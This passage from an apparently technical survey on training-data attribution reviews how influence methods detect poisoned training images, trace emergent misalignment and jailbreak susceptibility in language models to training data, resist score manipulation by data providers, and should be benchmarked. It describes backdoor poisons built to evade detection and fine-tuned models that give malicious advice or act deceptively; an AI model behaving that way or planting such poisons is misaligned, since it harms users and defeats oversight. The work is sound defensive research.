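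They tested three attacks on ResNet-18 networks, with 50,000 training images in each data set. BadNet puts a small patch in the corner of an image and changes its label. The frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole image and also changes the label. Witches' Brew adds a faint pattern but keeps the correct label. The table compares the new method with the one it builds on, EK-FAC, an influence function that uses an approximate curvature matrix. The counts of innocent images are rough because they are calculated from the published detection and precision rates.

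| Attack and data set (from Li and colleagues) | Poisoned images | Found by Δ-Influence | Innocent images flagged by Δ-Influence | Innocent images flagged by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 3,300 | 17,000 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19.4% | 2,800 | 11,000 |
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 99.1% | 2,300 | 12,000 |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 100% | 4,200 | 13,000 |
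| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 62.4% | 3,600 | 15,000 |
| BadNet, CIFAR-100 | 350 | 96.9% | 600 | 7,000 |

After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The closest competing methods achieved this in three. Ordinary influence scores may perform no better than random selection. In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, 1% of the training images were poisoned, and so were 1.0% of the images that TRAK flagged.

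Only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison was flagged, but retraining without the flagged images removed the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead kept the flagged images and removed the other 80.6% of the poison, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a small part of the poison causes nearly all of the attack's effect. If so, low attribution scores for the rest are correct, and the fraction of planted examples a method finds is a misleading measure of its success.

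The flagged images included about 2,800 clean ones, and removing those may have helped to break the attack. The comparison run removed only poisoned images, so it can't rule this out. A run that removed only the 97 poisoned images the method found would show whether removing the clean images made a difference.

With the frequency trigger, however, the developer has to remove nearly all of the poisoned images before the model recovers. The harm is spread across the group, so a method that finds only the few strongest examples does not stop it.

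Searching for poison by starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a wrong answer was unreliable. Against the Witches' Brew attack, it found 84% of the poison on CIFAR-100 and stopped the attack, but on CIFAR-10 it found 8.4% and the attack still succeeded every time. Poisoned images can jointly affect the model's answer without having much influence on one another.

### Unsafe behaviour in language models

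Training data can harm a language model without looking harmful or coming from an attacker. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious advice or act deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, asked whether gradients connect the narrow training to the broader misbehavior.

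They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly misaligned answers. They then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how well their gradients aligned with the gradients of those answers. They measured the probability that a random insecure example scored above a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

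| Model that computes the gradients (from Reddy and colleagues) | Source of the bad answers | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Attribution clearly links Mistral's bad answers to the insecure code. For Qwen, it ranks a secure example above an insecure one in four out of ten comparisons, so the ranking is of little help to an inspector. When Qwen's gradients are used to trace Mistral's bad answers, the ranking is worse than chance, and an inspector relying on it would mostly blame the secure code. The signal also appears mainly after the damage is done, so in this setting the method would not have worked as a filter before training.

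The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but, according to the original experiment's description, not on the secure ones, so some of the separation may reflect which examples a model has already seen. Reddy and colleagues also did not retrain the models without the highest-scored code, which would have shown whether those examples caused the misalignment.

According to Reddy and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues (2026) approached the same problem by tracing internal features associated with emergent misalignment back to pre-training documents. They found that synthetic question-and-answer structure or model-generated phrasing appeared to matter.

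The larger experiment concerns harm spread across a very large training set. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model easier to jailbreak (talk into harmful answers), even when no example is objectionable. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning set, against 43,469 unsafe responses from another data set. To make this feasible, they compressed the gradients, used only the last four blocks of a small model, and dropped the curvature term. Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with the unsafe responses and trained four models on the rest, three times each.

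The table shows how often an automated jailbreak, which appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, succeeded against the finished models.

| Model (from Reddy and colleagues) | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
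| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The improvement is consistent, and most scores on capability tests stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and amounts to 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. Reductions were smaller, between 3 and 7 points, against a second jailbreak that builds up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. Removing data at random raised Qwen's rate by 4.3 points, so a difference of 3 points on one model may be partly chance.

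An inspector could not have done this by reading the top of the list, because the method removed almost 188,000 examples and many of them look ordinary, such as a greeting that gets the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" At 40% removal, Llama's jailbreak rate rose back to 39.0%, slightly above the rate for a model trained on all the data. The ranking is evidently informative near the top but not further down, and there is no visible boundary between the two parts.

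Such harm may not always be so spread out. Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples selected by their gradients. The jailbreak rate rose above 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. This shows that a few examples can be enough to do damage when a model trains on nothing else, but not that they account for the damage in a mixture of a million.

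### Poisons meant to stay hidden

In most of these tests, nobody is trying to defeat attribution. The handwritten zeros, the mislabelled car and the BadNet patch are ordinary poisons, which an attacker builds to change the model without trying to evade attribution. The insecure code and the Tulu 3 examples are not attacks at all, as Reddy and colleagues point out.

Witches' Brew, the frequency trigger and the attacks that keep correct labels are stealthier in that they evade human inspection or content filters. But an image that looks harmless can still have a gradient that pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Catching these attacks is good evidence that influence scores find examples that inspection misses, but weak evidence that they would work against an attacker who also computes the scores.

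Of the four studies, only Hammoudeh and Lowd's describes such an adaptive attack. Their attacker optimises the planted examples to evade GAS, and they report that their method remained effective. In their general threat model, the attacker may know the clean training data, the training settings and any pretrained starting weights, but not the random seed. This is a demanding test, since many real attackers would know less. But it covers only one method and one way of optimising against it, and a different attacker might do better.

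One argument is that evasion has a natural limit. To change an answer, the planted data must move the model towards it at some point during training, so a method that checks many checkpoints should detect the effect. An attacker can manipulate the gradients at the end of training more easily than those throughout training. The argument is strongest when the attacker can plant only a few examples, because each must then have a large effect. If the attacker can plant thousands, each can have a small effect and rank among ordinary data.

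That makes the number of planted examples important. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Defenders must then search more data for the same number of poisoned examples, but the finding also suggests that attackers do not need to spread the harm over a growing share of the data, which would be the harder case for influence scores.

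Li and colleagues tested their method on three attacks that predate it, so none was designed to evade it. The method relies on the poison's influence collapsing when the label and the image change. An attacker who knew this would look for poison whose influence survives such changes, but it is unknown how hard that would be. Reddy and colleagues also did not test their filter on data designed to evade it. They suggest combining their fast gradients with existing detection methods, including Shan and colleagues' *Poison Forensics* (2022), which traces an observed attack back to the training points responsible.

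### When innocent data rank high

The tracing methods that catch the most poisoned examples can also flag many clean ones. With the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues flagged all 500 poisoned images and about 3,300 clean ones. Their best precision on the two CIFAR data sets was 37.3%, so even in that case most of the flagged images were clean.

If the developer only wants a working model, this does little harm. In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 91.0% after deleting the flagged images and 92.2% after deleting only poisoned ones. If the developer also withholds payment or bans the providers, that harms people who did nothing wrong. Members of the photography club who happened to photograph foxgloves in poor light would be likely suspects, because their pictures resemble the ones the app gets wrong.

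Δ-Influence identifies poisoned images more precisely when it is given more misclassified test images. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, its precision against BadNet rose from 49.0% with one such image to 66.7% with five, and barely changed with ten. Against the frequency trigger, precision rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. The clean images it still flags therefore have something in common with the poisoned ones that adding test images does not remove.

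Leverage corrections can also move harmless data up the ranking. For example, the only photograph of a rare fern has high leverage because the model has no other training data on ferns. Its large score accurately estimates its effect but doesn't show whether it is harmful, so someone still has to look at it.

In the Tulu 3 experiment, gradient alignment removed some data that teach safe behaviour. It removed 39% and 41% of two subsets that deal with harmful requests, and the language-model judge removed 33% and 44% of the same subsets. One example that gradient alignment removed is a refusal to help somebody share illegal pornography. A refusal and an unsafe answer may have similar gradients because they respond to similar requests.

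Reddy and colleagues also compared the removed and kept examples within each subset. Removed maths examples contained failed program runs 1.71 times as often as kept ones, and in one set of conversations the filter removed English at 1.46 times the rate of other languages. They stress that these patterns are suggestive and do not show that failed programs or English make a model unsafe. A developer who made such a pattern a rule would penalise whole groups of contributors because of a correlation.

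An attacker can exploit false alarms. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that somebody could plant data to trigger excessive deletion, and suggest capping how much the method may remove before a person investigates. An attacker can also raise the influence of somebody else's data, as with the mislabelled copies of the ship. A developer can shift blame without changing the data, by choosing which model to release.

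A provider under suspicion might ask the developer to retrain without its photographs and see whether the wrong answer persists. If the answer disappears, the provider's data were necessary for it, but that could also be true of clean photographs on which a poison depends. The answer can also persist when the provider is guilty. For example, if two sellers each supplied one copy of the poisoned example in the least-squares fit, removing either copy lowers the slope only from 0.952 to 0.909, and each seller can cite that result in its defence. The slope falls to 0 only if the developer removes both copies, and the developer would first need a reason to suspect the two sellers together.

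## Whether benchmarks should test for manipulation

A developer who needs an attribution method, whether to pay photographers or to trace a wrong answer, can consult a benchmark, which is a shared set of data, models and tests for comparing methods. The argument for testing manipulation in benchmarks has four premises:

1. People use attribution scores where somebody gains by moving them.
2. The same attack moves the scores of some methods further than those of others.
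3. Existing benchmarks do not reveal this difference.
4. Researchers can measure the difference and get much the same answer each time.

If all four premises are true, a developer who follows today's benchmarks can unknowingly pick a method that is easy to manipulate. In that case, benchmark designers should publish a measure of resistance to manipulation next to the measures of accuracy. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

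### Who gains by moving scores

The case for testing is clearest when scores determine payment, although the evidence, as with STIM's licence and Maestro, is more about plans than practice. Gao and colleagues describe a hospital consortium that divides reimbursement by each site's contribution to detecting rare conditions, and a marketplace that uses score thresholds to remove suppliers, but both are illustrative examples rather than reports of schemes in operation.

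Benchmark developers also promote the use of attribution to decide payments. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025), a benchmark for language models, names fair pricing of data among the purposes of attribution. *dattri* (Deng, Li et al., 2024), a library of attribution methods with its own benchmark, names copyright compensation. Anyone who recommends a method for deciding payments has some duty to consider that the people being paid may try to manipulate the scores.

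### How far the same attack moves different methods

The methods differ by design in how they respond to copying and misreporting. Exact copies raised an attacker's Data Shapley score and lowered its Banzhaf score, and the overvaluation attack raised Data Shapley scores but left Truth-Shapley unchanged. The formulas predict these results, so they should hold on other data too.

The evidence for altered photographs is much more limited. The main results of Wang and colleagues come from different methods on different data, but an appendix reports how three methods scored the same attacks on the same task, recognising small images of handwritten digits. The attacker supplied about 3% of the training images. The last column of the table converts the rise in compensation share into extra income from a $1,000 fund.

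| Attack and method (from Wang and colleagues) | Honest share | Share after attack | Score gain | Extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Attack, Data Shapley | 0.0152 | 0.0435 | 2.86 | $28 |
| Shadow Attack, influence function | 0.0496 | 0.1004 | 2.02 | $51 |
| Shadow Attack, TRAK | 0.0392 | 0.0936 | 2.39 | $54 |
| Outlier Attack, Data Shapley | 0.0112 | 0.0218 | 1.95 | $11 |
| Outlier Attack, influence function | 0.0186 | 0.0442 | 2.38 | $26 |
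| Outlier Attack, TRAK | 0.0160 | 0.0412 | 2.58 | $25 |

The order of the methods depends on both the attack and the measure. Data Shapley has the largest score gain under the Shadow Attack and the smallest under the Outlier Attack. But its dollar loss is the smallest under both attacks, because the share it assigns without an attack is so low that even a large multiple of it is a small sum.

The gaps between methods are also small compared with the variation within one method. When TRAK scored a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Shadow Attack's gain was 1.6 with a training set of 16,000 images and 2.2 with 11,000. It was 8.2 when the developer also trained on cropped and transformed copies of the images. Across methods, the largest gain is less than 1.5 times the smallest under either attack in the table. Wang and colleagues gave no error margins for this comparison and did not measure the real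 effect. For altered data, the premise is plausible, but no clean comparison supports it.

### What current benchmarks test

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, compare eleven methods of valuing data. The table sets their benchmark beside the other two.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What makes the test hard |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenDataVal* | Finding wrong labels; finding noisy features; removing or adding examples in order of value | Random label flips and random noise |
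| *dattri* | Predicting the effect of removing one example; predicting the outputs of models trained on subsets; finding wrong labels | Random subsets and label flips |
| *DATE-LM* | Choosing training data; finding toxic or biased data; tracing facts to their sources | Harmless look-alikes and swapped names |

None of the three benchmarks includes an adversary. OpenDataVal also has a public leaderboard on which entrants look for wrong labels, but nobody chose those labels to evade a valuation method.

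The toxicity test in DATE-LM comes closest to testing for manipulation. Jiao and colleagues mix fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and check how near the top each method ranks them. In a harder version, the ordinary data include refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the refusals lowered the score of LESS, a gradient-based method, from 0.627 to 0.372. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

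Refusals cause false alarms because they are harmless data that look harmful. Someone hiding a poisoned example does the opposite and makes harmful data score like harmless data. The unsafe examples here were not written to keep their attribution scores low, so a good result is evidence that a method finds harmful data nobody tried to hide, not that it finds concealed data. Still, a harder test can change the ranking of methods. On both Llama models, LESS beat plain gradient similarity without the refusals and lost to it with them.

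The methods that do best on benchmarks without manipulation are not necessarily the hardest to manipulate. Jiang and colleagues rate Data Shapley above a random baseline on all four tasks, and the Banzhaf value on only two. A payer who followed these ratings would choose Data Shapley, which rewards copies more than unscaled Banzhaf scores do. The evidence for altered images is weaker. Deng and colleagues find that TRAK generally does best on neural networks in the dattri benchmark, but it was never the least manipulated method in the digits comparison.

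All four people who devised the Shadow and Outlier attacks are among dattri's ten authors, so the omission is not due to ignorance of the attacks. They also used dattri's code to run the attribution methods in their attack experiments. Work on dattri has since moved towards larger models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that can score training data for models of up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors, and compares it with three other libraries on efficiency, compatibility and extensibility.

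### Whether the measurement can be repeated

Jiang and colleagues ran their noise tests 50 times and published 95% confidence intervals, so repeating such a benchmark is practical on small models. Zheng and colleagues repeated their overvaluation experiments 15 times. Altered data are harder to assess because score gains are unstable when the honest share is small.

The largest relative gain that Wang and colleagues report, 31-fold, took the attacker from almost nothing to an ordinary share. With TRAK and a small network on handwritten digits, the Shadow Attack multiplied the attacker's share by 3.2 with 6,000 training images, 4.2 with 11,000 and 31 with 16,000. In the last case, the share was 0.0002 without the attack and 0.0062 with it. If the attacker supplied 100 images, as in the main experiments, an even split of the places would have given it 0.00625. In dollars, the 31-fold gain was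 by far the smallest of the three.

Zheng and colleagues similarly report that their attack raised Data Shapley scores by up to 210% and a leave-one-out score by four orders of magnitude, the latter probably because the score was close to zero before the attack. Publishing the shares as well as the ratios would make such cases easy to recognise.

The extra work should be feasible for small models. Wang and colleagues trained 50 stand-in models for each Shadow Attack, while some of the accuracy tests in dattri need hundreds or thousands of training runs. For large language models, Jiao and colleagues consider even hundreds of runs infeasible. A benchmark at that scale could measure how much the scores changed, but not whether the training data's real effect on the model changed too.

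### When the influence is real

One objection is that a raised score may be correct, as it would be for Koh and Liang's altered images, which did change the model. A benchmark that penalises a method for such a rise would favour methods that miss real changes.

A benchmark that publishes only score gains can favor methods that understate real changes in a training example's effect. Suppose an attack triples a photograph's real effect on the model. One method's score also triples, while another's rises by only a fifth. The second method looks more resistant, but it has understated the change. This shows up in the unmatched gain, which is the factor by which the score grew divided by the factor by which the real effect grew. It is 1 for the first method and 0.4 for the second. A benchmark can therefore avoid the problem by also measuring the real effect, though this requires retraining the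 model.

A benchmark for payment schemes also has to measure usefulness, because even a perfect unmatched gain would not show a payer whether real influence is useful.

### Scores that never move

If a benchmark measured only resistance to manipulation, a useless method that gives every photograph the same score would rank first, because no alteration can change its scores. Researchers could also improve their results by making their methods less sensitive to everything.

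A method can resist manipulation only because its scores are uninformative, and this may already have happened with methods designed to resist copied data. Jiang and colleagues tested the volume-based Shapley value, which is designed so that copies do not inflate it, and it did no better than random numbers on any of their four tasks. Feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, has the same problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that a model may reach maximal attribution robustness only after its accuracy has collapsed to chance, so it reports accuracy, training time and design constraints beside robustness. Benchmarks for training-data attribution can likewise publish resistance beside accuracy, so that readers can rule out methods that are resistant but uninformative.

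Equal scores can also be manipulated, since a flat payment per photograph rewards people for submitting copies. An equal split may still be sensible for a payer who finds no method that is both accurate and resistant to manipulation.

### Attacks that go out of date

Once a benchmark publishes its attacks, people can design methods that withstand those attacks but fail against new ones. A payer who sees a method listed as "resistant" might then drop other safeguards and end up worse off than with no test.

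Experience with feature attribution supports this worry. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers responded to early attacks by training models to withstand the attacks in the current tests. The designers of one explanation method, GreedyAS, also proposed a robustness measure that the method optimises, so it can be expected to beat other methods on that measure. In federated learning, the older Shadow and Outlier attacks moved clients' ranks much less than an attack built for that setting, so a benchmark that used only those two would have made credit assignment in federated learning look safer than it is.

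When an attribution method fails a manipulation test, the result remains informative even after the attack is old. If a published attack doubles an attacker's income, a payer knows that the method allows at least that much gain. A pass shows only that one known attack did not work. The fact that attacks become old is therefore a good reason not to certify any method as resistant, but a weak reason to withhold the failures.

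Stronger attacks than those published so far are probably also possible. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model, the gain rose only from 6.4 to 6.6 for logistic regression and from 1.9 to 2.3 for ResNet-18. But these attacks still aimed to increase the model's error on the altered images, not the attribution score itself. An attacker who optimised the exact score in use might gain more.

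### When the payment rule or the trainer is at fault

Attacks succeed partly because some rules pay only for top places, some payers do not know who owns an account, and some developers choose a convenient model. These problems lie outside the attribution method, so on this view, comparing methods distracts from contracts, identity checks and proof of training.

The payment rule affects how much an attack gains. When Wang and colleagues paid only for test cases that the model had classified correctly, the Shadow Attack's gain on ResNet-18 rose from 2.2 to 3.2, while the Outlier Attack's gain on logistic regression fell from 6.4 to 5.5. But a benchmark can keep the payment rule fixed and vary the attribution method, as their digits experiment did. For Data Shapley and related methods, the same formula often serves as both the method and the payment rule, so comparing the methods also compares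 the rules.

The developer's choice of model is a more serious problem, because ranking attribution methods on honestly trained models cannot detect it. The choice of method still matters somewhat. A developer can change influence scores by searching for model weights that produce the scores they want, but this doesn't affect Data Shapley scores computed by training new models. A developer who uses Data Shapley can instead choose a performance measure that gives favorable scores.

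### What feature attribution teaches

Kiourti and colleagues raise another objection, about feature attribution, that also applies to training-data attribution. The usual test of feature attribution adds a small change to a picture and checks whether the explanation stays similar. If the network itself reacts strongly to the change, its explanation should change too, so the test measures the network's weakness instead of the method's. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered pictures, and noise of at most 0.06 raised that to 85%.

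Their alternative compares only pictures that the network treats alike:

$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2,\qquad |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\quad \|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho$$

Here $g$ is the explanation, $F_y$ is the network's raw output for the class it predicted, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ limit how far the outputs and the pictures may differ. A lower value means a more robust method. A small generator, trained separately for each picture, produces suitable variants.

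One study compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three image datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). An older measure ranked Integrated Gradients, a common explanation method, last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the badly trained one. On each dataset, the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

That consistency is encouraging but does not prove that the order is right, since a measure that always produced the same list would be just as consistent. Kiourti and colleagues also set a loose limit on the output difference, $\delta = 5$. A change of 5 in one raw output multiplies the odds of that class by about 150 if the others stay the same. Two pictures can also get the same output for different reasons, in which case their explanations should differ. Kiourti and colleagues found that Smooth Grad, the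 second most robust method, was the least faithful to the network, so it remains unclear whether robustness and faithfulness conflict.

Benchmarks for training-data attribution also need to separate justified changes in scores from errors, and they should test each method on several networks. If TRAK is easier to manipulate than influence functions on one network and harder on another, the cause may be the network, and a single ranking would be misleading. This is a real possibility because TRAK's results already vary widely.

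Matching the outputs, as in feature attribution, does not work for training-data attribution. In feature attribution the network stays fixed while the picture changes, but altering a training photograph changes the network. Even two networks that classify every test picture identically can give different attribution scores, as when a developer scales the weights. However, Kiourti and colleagues point out that a correct answer is often unavailable for feature attribution, whereas retraining provides a noisy one for training-data attribution. An evaluator can therefore compare the change in the score directly with the change in the real effect.

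The right test also depends on who will use the results. A researcher improving an attribution method needs to know whether the method or the network caused a change in scores. Someone who pays for data based on those scores loses the same money either way, so they need a test of the method and network together.

### Which uses the argument covers

The case for testing for manipulation is strongest when attribution scores determine payment. Data providers then have a clear motive to manipulate the scores, the formulas respond differently to copies and misreporting, and current benchmarks can lead a payer to choose the more vulnerable formula. Benchmark designers could publish results for copies and misreporting now. They also have reason to compare methods on altered photographs, but cannot yet say which method is safer.

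In a hostile audit, the person with a reason to manipulate scores is usually the developer, who controls the model. Yadav and colleagues attacked only influence functions on linear classifiers, so it is unknown whether other methods would resist manipulation better. A ranking based on altered photographs would give an auditor little information about manipulation by a developer. Auditors need tests in which the developer chooses the model and wants to lower some scores, not only raise them.

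A benchmark for tracing harmful outputs should include poison designed to get a low attribution score. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their own method against an adaptive attack, and a benchmark could apply the same kind of attack to every method it compares. It should also count how often innocent data rank high, because an attacker may want a rival's photographs blamed and deleted.

The argument for testing manipulation does not apply to a developer debugging data it collected itself, because nobody gains by changing the scores. Random label errors are a fair model of the developer's problem, and OpenDataVal and dattri already test for those. Choosing a method for its resistance to manipulation could leave this developer with a less accurate one. The argument does apply to data bought from outsiders or taken from the open web, since a stranger may have planted some of it.

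## How to measure resistance to manipulation

Suppose the plant app's developer is choosing between several attribution methods and wants to know which one a provider could exploit most. An evaluator must measure how far an attack moves each method's scores and how much of that movement reflects the data's real effect on the model. Published attack studies cover most of the necessary steps, but a single study rarely covers all of them.

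### Stating the threat model

The evaluator first writes down the threat model. Otherwise, two evaluators could test the same method against attackers of very different strength, and their results would not be comparable.

Wang and colleagues give a good example of such a statement. They assume that the attacker cannot see the other providers' data, the test cases or anyone's scores, and that the developer keeps most of its training data from one round to the next.

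An evaluator can test assumptions about the attacker's knowledge by weakening them. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker stand-in models (ResNet-9) smaller than the developer's ResNet-18. The Shadow Attack's score gain fell only from 2.17 to 2.06, so exact knowledge of the network mattered little in that setting.

The limits on the attacker need numbers, but Gao and colleagues don't give one for their accuracy tolerance. For the plant app, usable limits might let the seed company alter 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels per pixel, send 10,000 queries to the released model, and lower its accuracy by at most half a point.

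The person who chooses the attribution method may be an attacker. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data's influence. The evaluator should therefore fix the method and its settings before computing any scores. If the threat model includes a litigant who chooses the method afterwards, the evaluator should report the range of scores the litigant could defend.

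### Five versions of one training set

The evaluator then trains the app's model on several versions of the same 10,000 photographs, changing only the seed company's 1,000.

| The seed company's photographs | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| Left honest | The score before any manipulation |
| Changed at random | The rise in score that any change of this size would cause |
| Altered by one attack, the same for every method | Comparing the methods |
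| Altered by an attack designed for one method | The gain open to an attacker who knows the method |
| Removed | The real effect, for both the honest and the altered photographs |

Every method scores the same trained models, so differences in score gain come from the method or chance, not from an easier data set. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same principle to language models with a benchmark that fixes the training procedure and changes one property of the text at a time, such as how many documents repeat a fact.

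Random changes used for comparison have to be as large as the attacker's to show how much of the gain comes from aiming the changes, because noise alone has raised scores in some experiments and not in others. Counting the test cases on which the attacker gains or loses paid places also helps. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-18, the Shadow Attack gained places on 65.5% of test cases and lost them on 8.6%, while random changes gained places on 36.7% and lost them on 20.3%. An attack would be less worrying if its whole gain came from a handful of test cases, because the gain might disappear with a different sample of users' photographs.

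### Measuring the real effect

To tell an inflated score from a deserved one, the evaluator needs to know the training example's real effect on the model. Training is random, so comparing one model trained with the example and one trained without it is not enough. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for very large data sets, includes a careful measurement of these effects on the smallest GPT-2 language model. The experiment fixed 50 training examples before computing any scores, so that the check did not favour examples the method had ranked highly. For each of 50 random seeds, it then trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order, which cancels part of the randomness. The attribution scores were averaged over the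 50 full-data models, so that they described the same thing as the measured effects.

Testing one provider takes far fewer training runs because the evaluator removes all its photographs together. The model trained without them is also the same whether the photographs were honest or altered, so the evaluator can use the same runs without them for both comparisons.

Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator trains 25 models on each version. On average, the honest photographs add 2.0 points of accuracy and the altered ones add 2.4. The real gain is 2.4/2.0 = 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the runs are independent. So even 75 training runs leave some doubt about whether the altered photographs affect the model more than the honest ones do. Sharing seeds would reduce the error, as would measuring the model's confidence on each test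 case instead of its accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips.

### An adaptive attack for each method

Using the same attack on every method makes the results easier to compare, but it may make some methods look more robust than they are. The Shadow Attack raises a gradient dot product, so it is well suited to attacking methods that resemble a dot product and may miss the weaknesses of the rest. The evaluator should therefore also attack each method using its formula, changing the photographs to raise that method's score on stand-in models.

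Each adaptive attack should get the same number of queries, stand-in models and optimisation steps. If the evaluator tries ten attacks on one method and two on another, the first will probably look weaker for that reason alone. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* notes that its attacks are templates and that it did not derive a rational attacker's best response. Any attack that an evaluator designs by hand may also be weaker than the best response.

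An attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the evaluator should report the largest gain from any attack on each attribution method. But picking the largest of several noisy results overstates the gain. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the attack on some random seeds and measuring its gain on others.

With three methods and 25 seeds, the procedure needs 175 runs, 25 for each of the four shared versions and 25 for each of the three adaptive attacks. The stand-in models add to this total, as do the runs Data Shapley needs to compute its scores. This is a reasonable amount of work for an image classifier of moderate size.

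### An invented scorecard

The figures in this table are invented. The seed company's altered photographs have a real gain of 1.2, and the random changes do not change the real effect. Accuracy on honest data is the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, the company's honest score is 10 out of a total of 100, and the developer divides $1,000 in proportion to the scores.

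| Invented method | Score gain, random changes | Score gain, attack | Unmatched gain | Accuracy on honest data | Company's income after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.45 | $308 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.35 | $143 |
| Constant score | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | $100 |

The company would earn $100 for honest photographs. If the score rose exactly as much as the real effect, it would reach 12 and the company would earn $118. Compared with that amount, method A overpays the company by $190, method B overpays it by $25, and the constant score underpays it by $18.

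The target for the unmatched gain is 1 because a score should follow the real effect in both directions. If the lowest value were treated as best, the constant score would rank first.

Even the distance from 1 is misleading here. The constant score is 0.17 away from 1 and method B is 0.25 away, so the constant score appears better even though it is useless. It comes this close only because the real effect hardly changed. If the altered photographs had tripled their real effect, the constant score would have an unmatched gain of 0.33. The evaluator should therefore include an honest improvement with a large real gain, such as replacing blurred photographs with sharp ones, and check that the scores rise with it.

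The accuracy column immediately reveals the flaw in the constant score, so it is worth printing beside every robustness figure. It also shows that B's resistance comes with lower accuracy, since B predicts the effect of honest data less well than A does. A developer who pays strangers for data might accept that loss.

The table should also report the uncertainty in the real gain. With a standard error of 0.16, the real gain could plausibly lie between about 0.9 and 1.5. Method A's unmatched gain then lies between about 2.6 and 4.5, so it fails the test throughout that range. Method B's lies between about 1.0 and 1.7, so the experiment has not shown that B's scores are inflated.

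### Models too large to retrain

Training even one copy of a large language model per version of the data may cost too much. Measuring the real effect over many seeds and training full-size stand-in models for every adaptive attack are then out of reach. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, has a command that checks scores against hundreds of retraining runs, and it offers a different test for models that can't be retrained that often.

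A smaller model is the most direct substitute. The evaluator runs the whole procedure on it and reports that the results are for a small model. It should come from the same architecture family as the model it replaces, as Zhang and colleagues advise for scores that haven't been manipulated. The gain from an attack may not carry over to a larger model, which the evaluator could examine by repeating the test at two or three sizes.

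Fine-tuning also reduces the work, because the evaluator can keep the large base model and retrain only on a small added data set. The added data can be fictional, so that the evaluator knows the source of each fact. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued training nine language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on a collection built from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They then asked questions that only those articles could answer, and checked whether an attribution method ranked a correct source among its top ten documents.

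The collection also contains "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or alter the facts needed for the answer. An evaluator could test for manipulation by having a provider replace its articles with such versions and checking whether the provider's score falls. Finding the document that supports an answer is hard even without an attacker. Averaged over all the models and five ways of phrasing the questions, the best of eleven text-search methods succeeded 37.3% of the time, and a ranker trained for the purpose succeeded 52.2% of the time. However, a document can support an answer without having had much effect on the model, and the test measures only support.

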